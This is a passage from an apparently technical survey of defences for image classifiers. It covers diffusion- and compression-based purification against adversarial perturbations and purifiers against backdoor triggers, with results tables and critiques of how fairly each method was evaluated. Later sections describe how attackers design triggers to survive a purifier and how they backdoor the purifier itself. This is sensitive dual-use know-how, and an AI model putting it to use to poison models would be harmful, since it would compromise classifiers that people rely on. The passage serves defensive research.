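For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11%, and clean accuracy from 89.26% to 89.94%. Under the attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, robust accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Extra training on clean pictures did not improve a similar purifier, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain. Robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the noise, as expected if the model had learned to remove more of the perturbation. The benefit extended to classifiers not used in the training. On ImageNet, however, robust accuracy under the stronger attack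 rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%, a gain of about five pictures out of 1,024.

Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, adding more randomness to DiffPure's reverse process. This raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy by four points. Combining both changes gave a robust accuracy of 65.23%. The two sources of robustness can therefore add up, although only the extra randomness reduced clean accuracy.

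### PurSAMERE

A purifier that doesn't rely on randomness leaves the attacker no draws to guess. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, fix the seeds of their purifier and assume that the attacker knows them. The purifier searches near the input for a picture x with a low reconstruction error,

R(x) = E‖ε + σs(x + σε)‖²,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and s is a score network. This is essentially the prediction error that Chen and colleagues reduced in their likelihood-ascent purifier. For small σ,

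R(x) ≈ d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s(x)),

where d is the number of pixel values. The second term is smallest where the score is zero, which happens at peaks of the density but also at troughs and saddle points. The last term measures how the density curves and favours peaks.

An imperfect score network can create false low points in the error, which Hoang and colleagues expect to be narrow. At each of 232 steps, the purifier therefore moves a trial copy of the picture a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises the error fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the picture itself. This steers the search towards broad low regions, where small changes to the input should matter less. The purified picture must stay within a chosen Euclidean distance of the input.

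| Maximum distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, purifier ignored | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With 200 attack steps instead of 20, robust accuracy at the largest distance was still 67.9% on 1,000 images. Hoang and colleagues compare their 69.08% with 39.16%, the best result they cite from Liu and colleagues' known-noise test, which was for a purifier trained on perturbed images.

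That comparison isn't fair, because Liu and colleagues used exact gradients, while the attack on PurSAMERE treated the purifier as leaving the picture unchanged. The more a purifier shrinks perturbations, the worse this approximation gets, and taking more steps doesn't correct a wrong gradient. Wang and colleagues measured how much this can matter for diffusion purifiers. On ImageNet-style pictures with a limit of 4/255, an attack with the same approximation fooled a classifier behind DiffPure on 15.8% of pictures. An attack that followed gradients through a simpler diffusion purifier fooled it on 63.6%.

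Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images, so part of the robustness may come from that training. PurSAMERE shows that a deterministic purifier can keep clean accuracy high, but we won't know whether it removes perturbations until someone attacks it with better gradients.

### Compression with realistic detail

Lossy image compression is another way to purify without randomness. A compressor discards details to save space, and it may discard the perturbation too. Newer learned compressors fill in plausible detail when reconstructing the picture, such as a leaf texture that resembles the original without matching it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this realism affects robustness.

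They placed several compressors in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and attacked each with perturbations of up to 4/255. They used exact gradients, gradients that ignored the compressor, and gradients from a second network trained to imitate it. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under the strongest attack they ran on that compressor, with ten steps.

| Compressor | Low realism | High realism |
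|---|---|---|
| CRDR | 46.02% / 16.30% | 61.72% / 34.50% |
| MRIC | 52.80% / 26.68% | 63.06% / 39.00% |
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 78.73% / 0.98% | 61.53% / 11.83% |

The Hyperprior results show why the evaluation needed several attacks. Robust accuracy was 78.84% when the attack used exact gradients, about the same as with no attack, and replacing those gradients with random numbers worked equally well. The exact gradients evidently carried no useful information. Gradients from the imitating network reduced robust accuracy to 0.98%.

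Ten attack steps were too few to test CRDR's robustness. On 5,000 pictures, its robust accuracy with high realism fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. With low realism, it fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. Robust accuracy was still more than twice as high with high realism as with low realism, though part of the gain came from better clean accuracy. Of the pictures the classifier labelled correctly without an attack, it still labelled 31% correctly after 400 steps with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism.

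Räber and colleagues argue that hidden gradients don't explain the advantage, because the classifier's loss varied about as irregularly with high realism as with low. In both cases it varied much more irregularly than for the classifier alone, so both versions may hide gradients to some extent. The researchers suggest that realistic detail helps by covering the perturbation and keeping the picture similar to the classifier's training pictures. That would be a form of removal, although the purifier would return a natural picture that differs from the original.

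The remaining protection is modest. CRDR's accuracy is 35.88% under a ten-step attack with exact gradients, which Räber and colleagues describe as comparable to diffusion purifiers. After 400 steps, its accuracy is 19.22%, well below the 28.13% that Kang and colleagues measured for DiffPure. Adding CRDR to 11 adversarially trained classifiers lowered accuracy every time. Its main advantage is speed, since it makes classification only about four times slower.

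### Repeated submissions, votes and fixed seeds

Results from repeated submissions support the randomness explanation. When Kassis and colleagues scored DiffPure by its worst result over repeated submissions, its robust accuracy halved to 17%, close to the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knew the noise. The classifiers and attacks differed, so the match may be partly chance, but an attacker with enough attempts has less need to know the noise in advance.

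The evidence from voting is mixed. If each perturbation fooled the classifier on only a minority of draws, voting should have brought robust accuracy close to clean accuracy. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy with voting reached only 48%, so for nearly half of the pictures a single perturbation fooled the classifier on most draws.

Wang and colleagues' tests are evidence that such common directions do exist. They computed perturbations against a purifier other than DiffPure, with only three denoising steps, averaging over five draws. The same perturbations had a 63.6% success rate against DiffPure and fooled the classifier on 58% to 96% of pictures behind the other seven purifiers they tested. Liu and colleagues had argued that no common direction exists, because perturbations computed against 128 known draws at once raised the classifier's loss much less than perturbations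 computed for one known draw. But their test used a single gradient step, which is a weak way to search for a common direction.

With a fixed seed, robust accuracy depends on whether the attacker knows the seed. When Liu and Wei computed perturbations for one seed and tested them on another, robust accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet. When the seeds matched, it was 23.7% and 29.5%. A secret fixed seed would also make resubmitting the same picture useless, because the answer would never change. But consistent answers make it easier to estimate gradients from queries, as the query attack on ADP without added noise suggested.

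## Noise and purification against backdoor triggers

Much of diffusion purifiers' robustness against adversarial perturbations comes from randomness, because an attacker struggles to find one perturbation that works for every draw of noise. Randomness helps much less against a backdoor trigger, because the attacker doesn't compute anything at test time and the classifier has already learned to respond to the trigger wherever it is recognizable. A purifier therefore has to disrupt the trigger pattern enough that the classifier no longer recognizes it.

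### Why a trigger is a different target

An observer who knows both the clean picture and the change made to it can detect that change through strong noise. An untampered classifier has neither piece of information. A poisoned classifier is closer to the observer because it has learned the change, though it still lacks the clean picture. A trigger also often changes the picture more than an adversarial perturbation does. With noise at σ = 0.25, the observer would misjudge the largest possible change from a 2-by-2 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture about once in 500 billion images, compared with once in 4,000 for a perturbation of 8/255.

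Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, averaged a poisoned classifier's output over 40 noisy copies of each picture to test whether triggers survive noise. On a poisoned ImageNet classifier, the trigger kept working over a range of noise levels, whether or not a diffusion model denoised the copies first. This kind of smoothing does make a classifier more robust to adversarial perturbations.

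They also use smoothing to expose triggers. They change a clean picture step by step to raise the smoothed classifier's confidence in the attacker's label, and a pattern resembling the trigger appears. Without smoothing, the same procedure tends to produce meaningless speckle.

The defender has one advantage because the attacker must fix the pattern before training. A classifier may respond only to the exact pattern it learned, so moving or distorting the pattern can stop the attack. ShrinkPad does this by shrinking the picture and padding it back to full size at a random position. When Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate of a small patch from 100% to 2.85%. But when the attacker had varied the patch during training, 91.14% of attacks still succeeded.

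### A guarantee against poisoned training data

The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds for poisoned classifiers too, but many triggers are larger than the radii it can certify, which stay below 1.0 at σ = 0.25. The guarantee also concerns two inputs to the same classifier, so it does not cover how the poisoned data changed that classifier.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extend the guarantee to the training data. They add Gaussian noise to every training picture, train a classifier on the result, and repeat this with fresh noise up to 1,000 times. The classifiers then vote on each input. Let δ₁ to δ_r be the patterns that the attacker added to r training pictures. The vote stays the same as it would have been without those patterns if

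√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The right-hand side is the radius from ordinary randomized smoothing, but pA and pB are now the probabilities that a classifier trained on noisy data predicts the most common label and the runner-up. The left-hand side adds up the changes to all the poisoned pictures. If they all carry the same pattern, the pattern's maximum length is proportional to 1/√r.

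This makes the guarantee very narrow. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 classifiers that all agree, it can cover a total of at most about 0.5. If 5% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures carry the trigger, the guarantee holds only for patterns of length at most 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps in a single colour value.

Noise at test time has a different purpose here, because the classifiers were trained only on noisy images and do poorly on clean ones. Each classifier therefore adds its own noise pattern to every input. A hash of the trained model's file determines the pattern, so it is a fixed part of the classifier and the guarantee still holds. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the pattern raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. The guarantee comes from the noise in training, so a user who downloads a finished model can't obtain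 it by adding noise to the inputs.

Weber and colleagues tested triggers with a length of 0.1. The table gives their results for a trigger that changes one pixel.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, noisy training | Triggered pictures labelled correctly | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
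| Imagenette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns cover only pictures on which the attack had fooled the ordinarily trained classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low throughout because the researchers fine-tuned their classifiers on only 0.1% of the training pictures.

A certified prediction can still be wrong because of the attack. The guarantee compares the poisoned data with data that lacks the trigger but still has the attacker's false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still do damage through the labels alone.

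### How much noise a trigger survives

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, measured how well triggers withstand noise, using ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with 200 pictures each. They mixed each triggered picture x with Gaussian noise ε,

(1 − η)x + ηε,

and recorded the proportion η at which the poisoned classifier stopped returning the attacker's label. They also scored the trigger's visibility from 0 to 1, based on the structural similarity between the clean and triggered pictures.

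Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 all stopped working before the noise level η reached 0.18, and every trigger that still worked at higher noise was clearly visible. A slight warping of the picture, with a visibility of 0.005, stopped working at η = 0.07, while a wave pattern across the whole picture, with a visibility of 0.20, worked until η = 0.43. After rescaling the picture to its original contrast, η = 0.18 corresponds to a σ of about 0.22 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they run from −1 to 1, as in most diffusion models, it corresponds to a σ of about 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale.

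A trigger that scores as "faint" can still be easy to see, because the visibility score averages over the whole picture. For example, a black-and-white checkerboard in the corner scores only about 0.05. The measurement also records when the attacker's label disappears, which may happen long before or after the true label returns. When Yang and colleagues added noise without denoising, attack success fell to between 1% and 16%, but poison accuracy was only 17% to 50%.

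### Weak noise everywhere, strong noise in places

SampDetox, the purifier they built on these findings, works in two stages:

1. Add weak noise to the whole picture and remove it with a diffusion model. This should destroy faint triggers.
2. Compare the result with the input, pixel by pixel. Add stronger noise where the two differ most, and denoise again. This should destroy visible triggers while sparing the rest of the picture.

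The second stage assumes that a diffusion model trained on clean pictures will reconstruct a trigger less faithfully than its surroundings. (The published pseudocode scales the noise by the similarity instead of the difference, which would do the opposite, so it probably contains a slip.)

The recommended settings are 20 noising steps out of 1,000 for the first stage and up to 120 for the second. With the standard cosine schedule, these give σ of about 0.02 and up to about 0.10. Even the faint warp survived more noise in the measurement than the first stage adds, so the denoiser must be partly responsible for removing the trigger.

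Yang and colleagues justify the noise with a theorem like that of Nie and colleagues. But for a 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger on a grey background, the KL divergence between the clean and triggered pictures after Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 is still about 8,000 nats.

The table shows what each stage contributes on CIFAR-10. Each result gives the attack success rate, then poison accuracy.

| Trigger | Visibility | First stage only | Both stages |
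|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warping | 0.005 | 5.60% / 88.91% | 5.59% / 88.92% |
| Checkerboard in the corner | 0.052 | 6.61% / 88.15% | 2.11% / 90.15% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 0.067 | 1.86% / 86.65% | 1.96% / 86.65% |
| White apple | 0.137 | 46.86% / 35.51% | 1.86% / 89.95% |
| Waves across the whole picture | 0.185 | 92.33% / 9.48% | 11.03% / 65.06% |

The second stage makes little difference to faint triggers but is essential for the apple and the waves. The waves remain the hardest case, probably because they cover the whole picture and leave little of it clean.

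Attack success is also a limited measure for comparing settings. With up to 120 steps in the second stage, attack success on visible triggers averaged 2.34% and poison accuracy 85.22%. With 250 steps, attack success was almost the same, at 2.29%, but poison accuracy fell to 77.03%. The researchers chose both settings using the same ten attacks on which they report their main results, so performance on an unfamiliar trigger may be worse.

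Results also depend on the diffusion model's training data. In a face-recognition test with a patch trigger, replacing a diffusion model trained on faces with one trained on ImageNet lowered poison accuracy from 91.65% to 52.06% and clean accuracy from 92.06% to 55.47%. Attack success hardly changed, going from 1.36% to 1.57%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on faces raised both accuracies to about 89%.

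### Blurring before restoration

Another approach destroys the trigger with a blur and then asks a generative model to supply the missing detail. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, call their version ZIP. Let A be an operation that replaces each small block of pixels by its average, and A† one that copies the average back to every pixel in the block. Any picture x is then the sum of two parts:

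x = A†Ax + (x − A†Ax).

The first part is the blurred picture, and the second is the detail that blurring removes. ZIP starts a diffusion model from pure noise and, at each denoising step, pulls the first part towards the blurred input while the model generates the second. The pull weakens over the course of denoising so that the model can also correct some of what the blur left behind.

Apart from these late corrections, the method removes only as much of a trigger as blurring would. Shi and colleagues show that the basic version leaves A†Ap, the blurred form of the trigger p, in the output. Averaging over 4-by-4 blocks reduces independent noise by a factor of four and turns a fine checkerboard grey, but it leaves a smooth pattern almost unchanged.

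The comparison of ZIP with DiffPure on Imagenette used two triggers, a 9-by-9 patch of random colours and a fixed noise pattern blended into the whole picture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, attack success and poison accuracy.

| Purifier | Patch | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% / 94.5% / 15.0% | 86.1% / 99.9% / 10.2% |
| Blur only | 81.5% / 16.5% / 79.9% | 79.0% / 79.4% / 25.6% |
| DiffPure | 78.9% / 91.4% / 18.1% | 80.6% / 43.8% / 56.7% |
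| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.1% / 10.2% / 74.3% | 75.9% / 13.5% / 74.0% |
| ZIP | 84.1% / 7.6% / 84.0% | 81.4% / 8.4% / 78.4% |

DiffPure left the patch almost fully effective. An unusual block of colours can remain recognizable after noise is added and removed, much as a real detail would. Blurring the image before applying DiffPure removed most of the patch's effect. Neither blurring nor DiffPure alone was enough against the noise pattern, but together they cut attack success to 13.5%.

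Shi and colleagues adjusted ZIP to each attack, although they describe it as needing no knowledge of the attack. For the reported figures, they blurred the input over 2-by-2 blocks for the patch and 4-by-4 blocks for the noise pattern. With the smaller blur, 26.1% of noise-pattern attacks succeeded and poison accuracy was 63.5%. They also let the pull towards the blurred input fade at different rates for the two triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make these choices, although the larger blur worked fairly well for both.

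### Tags and embeddings as a guide

Yu and colleagues' purifier, SemPurify, also blurs the picture, but first passes the original to a separate image-tagging model. This model returns words such as "church" and "tower", along with an embedding that describes the picture in more detail. A text-to-image diffusion model then redraws the picture, using the blurred version for layout and the tags and embedding for content.

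The tags help because the tagging model never learned the trigger. In one example, a patch made the poisoned classifier label a church as a dog. The patch also added two tags to the tagging model's list, "daylight" and "lead to", but neither was related to dogs.

The embedding is a riskier guide, since it describes a picture that still contains the trigger. Yu and colleagues tested each kind of guidance on Imagenette with a cartoon blended faintly into the pictures:

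| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poison accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 56.78% | 0.31% | 60.22% |
| Embedding only | 73.42% | 6.96% | 72.58% |
| Both | 79.36% | 6.11% | 77.65% |

Tags alone almost eliminated the attack, but they describe the picture too loosely to restore it well. The embedding supplies the missing detail and probably some of the trigger. Using both isn't always better, since poison accuracy against a warping trigger was 82.70% with the embedding alone and 76.91% with both. However, the paper's main comparison reports 82.34% for what appears to be the same test with both, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

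### Six purifiers on three datasets

Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with ShrinkPad, ZIP, SampDetox, BDMAE and DataElixir. BDMAE looks for a suspicious region, masks it and fills it in, while DataElixir purifies only the inputs it flags as suspicious. Yu and colleagues used five attacks per dataset: a fixed patch, a patch that varied during training, a blended noise pattern, a blended cartoon and a slight warp. Each cell gives the averages for clean accuracy, attack success and poison accuracy.

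| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% / 99.9% / 10.1% | 98.1% / 99.8% / 5.9% | 86.2% / 89.9% / 18.8% |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3% / 21.9% / 43.5% | 51.4% / 8.5% / 44.7% | 77.8% / 20.3% / 58.5% |
| BDMAE | 88.3% / 40.3% / 45.9% | 97.3% / 26.2% / 65.7% | 80.7% / 35.7% / 44.8% |
| ZIP | 75.7% / 2.7% / 71.7% | 81.3% / 6.8% / 75.3% | 81.3% / 6.6% / 78.8% |
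| DataElixir | 88.6% / 1.3% / 68.9% | 94.8% / 13.6% / 34.3% | 86.3% / 34.4% / 55.7% |
| SampDetox | 78.1% / 0.9% / 74.5% | 51.9% / 5.3% / 47.0% | 85.7% / 29.4% / 59.1% |
| SemPurify | 86.3% / 1.2% / 85.0% | 90.8% / 2.4% / 85.8% | 83.7% / 3.2% / 82.6% |

Attack success and clean accuracy can each be misleading when used alone to judge a purifier. On traffic signs, SampDetox cut average attack success from 99.8% to 5.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 52%. On Imagenette, clean accuracy with SampDetox was 85.7%, almost the same as without a purifier, yet 97.7% of attacks with the blended noise pattern succeeded. A purifier can also fail when both measures look good, as with DataElixir on CIFAR-10, where the classifier still mislabelled nearly a third of the triggered pictures.

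Similarity to the input is no better as a measure. BDMAE's purified images were usually the most similar to the originals, partly because it left many triggers in place. Against a fixed patch on traffic signs, it had an attack success rate of 0.3% and a poison accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 92.8% for SemPurify. But when the trigger was a cartoon spread over the whole sign, 98.2% of attacks succeeded against BDMAE.

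SemPurify has the highest average poison accuracy on all three datasets, but its own developers ran the comparison. They found an average clean accuracy of 51.9% for SampDetox on traffic signs, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported between 92.6% and 97.5%. The differences in classifiers and in some of the triggers seem unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

The diffusion model is a likelier explanation. Yang and colleagues loaded a separate pretrained model for each dataset, whereas Yu and colleagues gave the rival methods no clean pictures from the task. If SampDetox ran with a model trained on other kinds of pictures, the loss would resemble the one in the face-recognition test. The comparison would then be fair for a defender without a suitable diffusion model, but it would understate how well SampDetox works with one. ZIP also did worse than its developers had reported. For the fixed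 patch on traffic signs, its poison accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 96.0% in their own test.

SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per 256-by-256 picture on an A100 graphics card, compared with 1.04 for ZIP, 12.2 for SampDetox and 15.3 for DataElixir. It needed 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any of the others.

Yu and colleagues also poisoned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. On Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects and animals, SemPurify cut attack success from 98.3% to 0.2% and reached a poison accuracy of 91.3%. ShrinkPad did almost as well, with 0.9% and 91.0%, and takes only about 5 milliseconds per picture. But on pictures of pets, 47.9% of attacks still succeeded against ShrinkPad, compared with 3.2% against SemPurify.

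### Triggers that survive purification

The blended noise pattern that defeated SampDetox on Imagenette succeeded in only 0.72% of attacks on CIFAR-10 after purification. Picture size may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues blended the pattern at a strength of 0.2, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 if the pattern's values are spread evenly between black and white. That is nearly three times the strength of SampDetox's first-stage noise. Because the denoiser is set to remove weaker noise, it may leave much of the pattern behind.

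At 256 by 256 pixels, the pattern's Euclidean length is eight times what it is at 32 by 32, so the classifier can more easily recognize a small remnant of it. Blurring works much better here because it averages out differences between neighbouring pixels. ZIP reduced attack success on the same trigger to 4.6%, and SemPurify reduced it to 0.3%.

An attacker could train a classifier to respond to Gaussian noise in general rather than to a fixed pattern. Noise that a purifier added and didn't fully remove might then trigger the backdoor on clean pictures. Neither SampDetox nor SemPurify tests such a trigger.

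Smooth triggers are difficult for the opposite reason. Blurring preserves the waves across the whole picture, and a denoiser can treat them like natural shading, much as DiffPure preserved smooth adversarial perturbations in the tests of Kassis and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues ran ZIP against the waves on CIFAR-10, 36.6% of attacks succeeded and poison accuracy was 35.6%. With Gaussian noise but no denoising, 91.3% of attacks succeeded. ShrinkPad reduced attack success to 8.4%, slightly lower than SampDetox's 11.0%, probably because resizing changes the spacing of the waves. Its poison accuracy was also lower, at 59.8% compared with 65.1%.

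Natural-looking content is harder still to remove. Yang and colleagues expect SampDetox to fail when the trigger is a physical object that the diffusion model has learned and that also matters to the classification. They tested a related case, with a trigger made of two natural pictures joined together. SampDetox lowered attack success only from 90.2% to 37.3%, and poison accuracy reached 38.5%. The purifier is not designed to remove objects that belong in ordinary photographs, and removing all of them would also destroy the information needed for classification.

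### Triggers designed with the purifier in mind

A backdoor attacker who expects a particular purifier can train the classifier to recognize triggered pictures after purification. Shi and colleagues tested this attack against ZIP on CIFAR-10. They poisoned the training data with triggered pictures that had already gone through the purifier, then used the original trigger at test time.

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then poison accuracy.

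| Purifier at test time | Patch | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% / 76.1% | 21.8% / 48.3% |
| ZIP with blur and greyscale, as the attacker expected | 79.9% / 28.0% | 75.2% / 33.0% |
| ZIP with blur only | 18.5% / 77.3% | 28.8% / 51.3% |
| ZIP with greyscale only | 73.5% / 32.9% | 40.7% / 36.2% |

The purifier that the attacker expected more than tripled the success rate of both attacks, because it turned the original trigger into the pattern that the classifier had learned. Using ZIP was therefore worse than using no purifier. Shi and colleagues conclude that switching transformations solves the problem, and they recommend using a variety of them. Their results support this for the blur but hardly for greyscale, with which 73.5% of the patch attacks still succeeded. An attacker could also prepare for several transformations at once, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

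Yang and colleagues also tested SampDetox against an attacker who prepares differently, by adding noise to the triggered training pictures so that the classifier learns to recognize the trigger through noise. With a corner patch as the trigger and the highest noise setting, 82.1% of attacks succeeded without a purifier and 2.3% with SampDetox. With a faint warp as the trigger, the same noise setting reduced attack success to 1.4% even without a purifier, leaving very few successful attacks for SampDetox to prevent.

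In these tests, a patch that withstands noise still fails after purification, so SampDetox does more than mask the patch with noise. The tests don't cover the kind of attacker used in the test of ZIP, who trains the classifier on the defense's own output. Such an attacker would be harder to defend against, because the classifier could learn whatever trace of the trigger remains after denoising.

Yu and colleagues did not test triggers designed to defeat SemPurify. The patch that varied during training was meant to survive methods such as ShrinkPad, and SemPurify kept its attack success rate to at most 7.3%. But an attacker who knew about SemPurify could look for a trigger that survives the blur or shows up in the embedding. Testing could start with the blended cartoon, which had attack success rates of 5% to 6% on traffic signs and Imagenette.

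### Purifiers that are themselves poisoned

All these methods rely on trustworthy models to clean the picture. Yu and colleagues state this assumption for their tagging model, and Yang and colleagues assume that their diffusion model's training data contain no information about triggers. Many defenders will download such models from the same kinds of sources as the suspect classifier, so these assumptions may not hold.

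Attackers can also plant backdoors in networks that take in one picture and return another, as a purifier does. Yu and colleagues tested a backdoor in a super-resolution network, which turns small pictures into sharper, larger ones. When the input contained the trigger, the network's output had a structural similarity of 0.86 to the attacker's chosen picture. Cleaning the input first with SemPurify reduced this to 0.20. On inputs without the trigger, SemPurify lowered the output's similarity to the correct picture from 0.89 to 0.78.

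If the purifier contained such a backdoor, a triggered input could make it return a picture the attacker chose. An untampered classifier would then label that picture correctly and still give the attacker the answer they wanted. Putting another purifier in front might help, as it did for the super-resolution network, but only if the attacker hasn't poisoned that one too.
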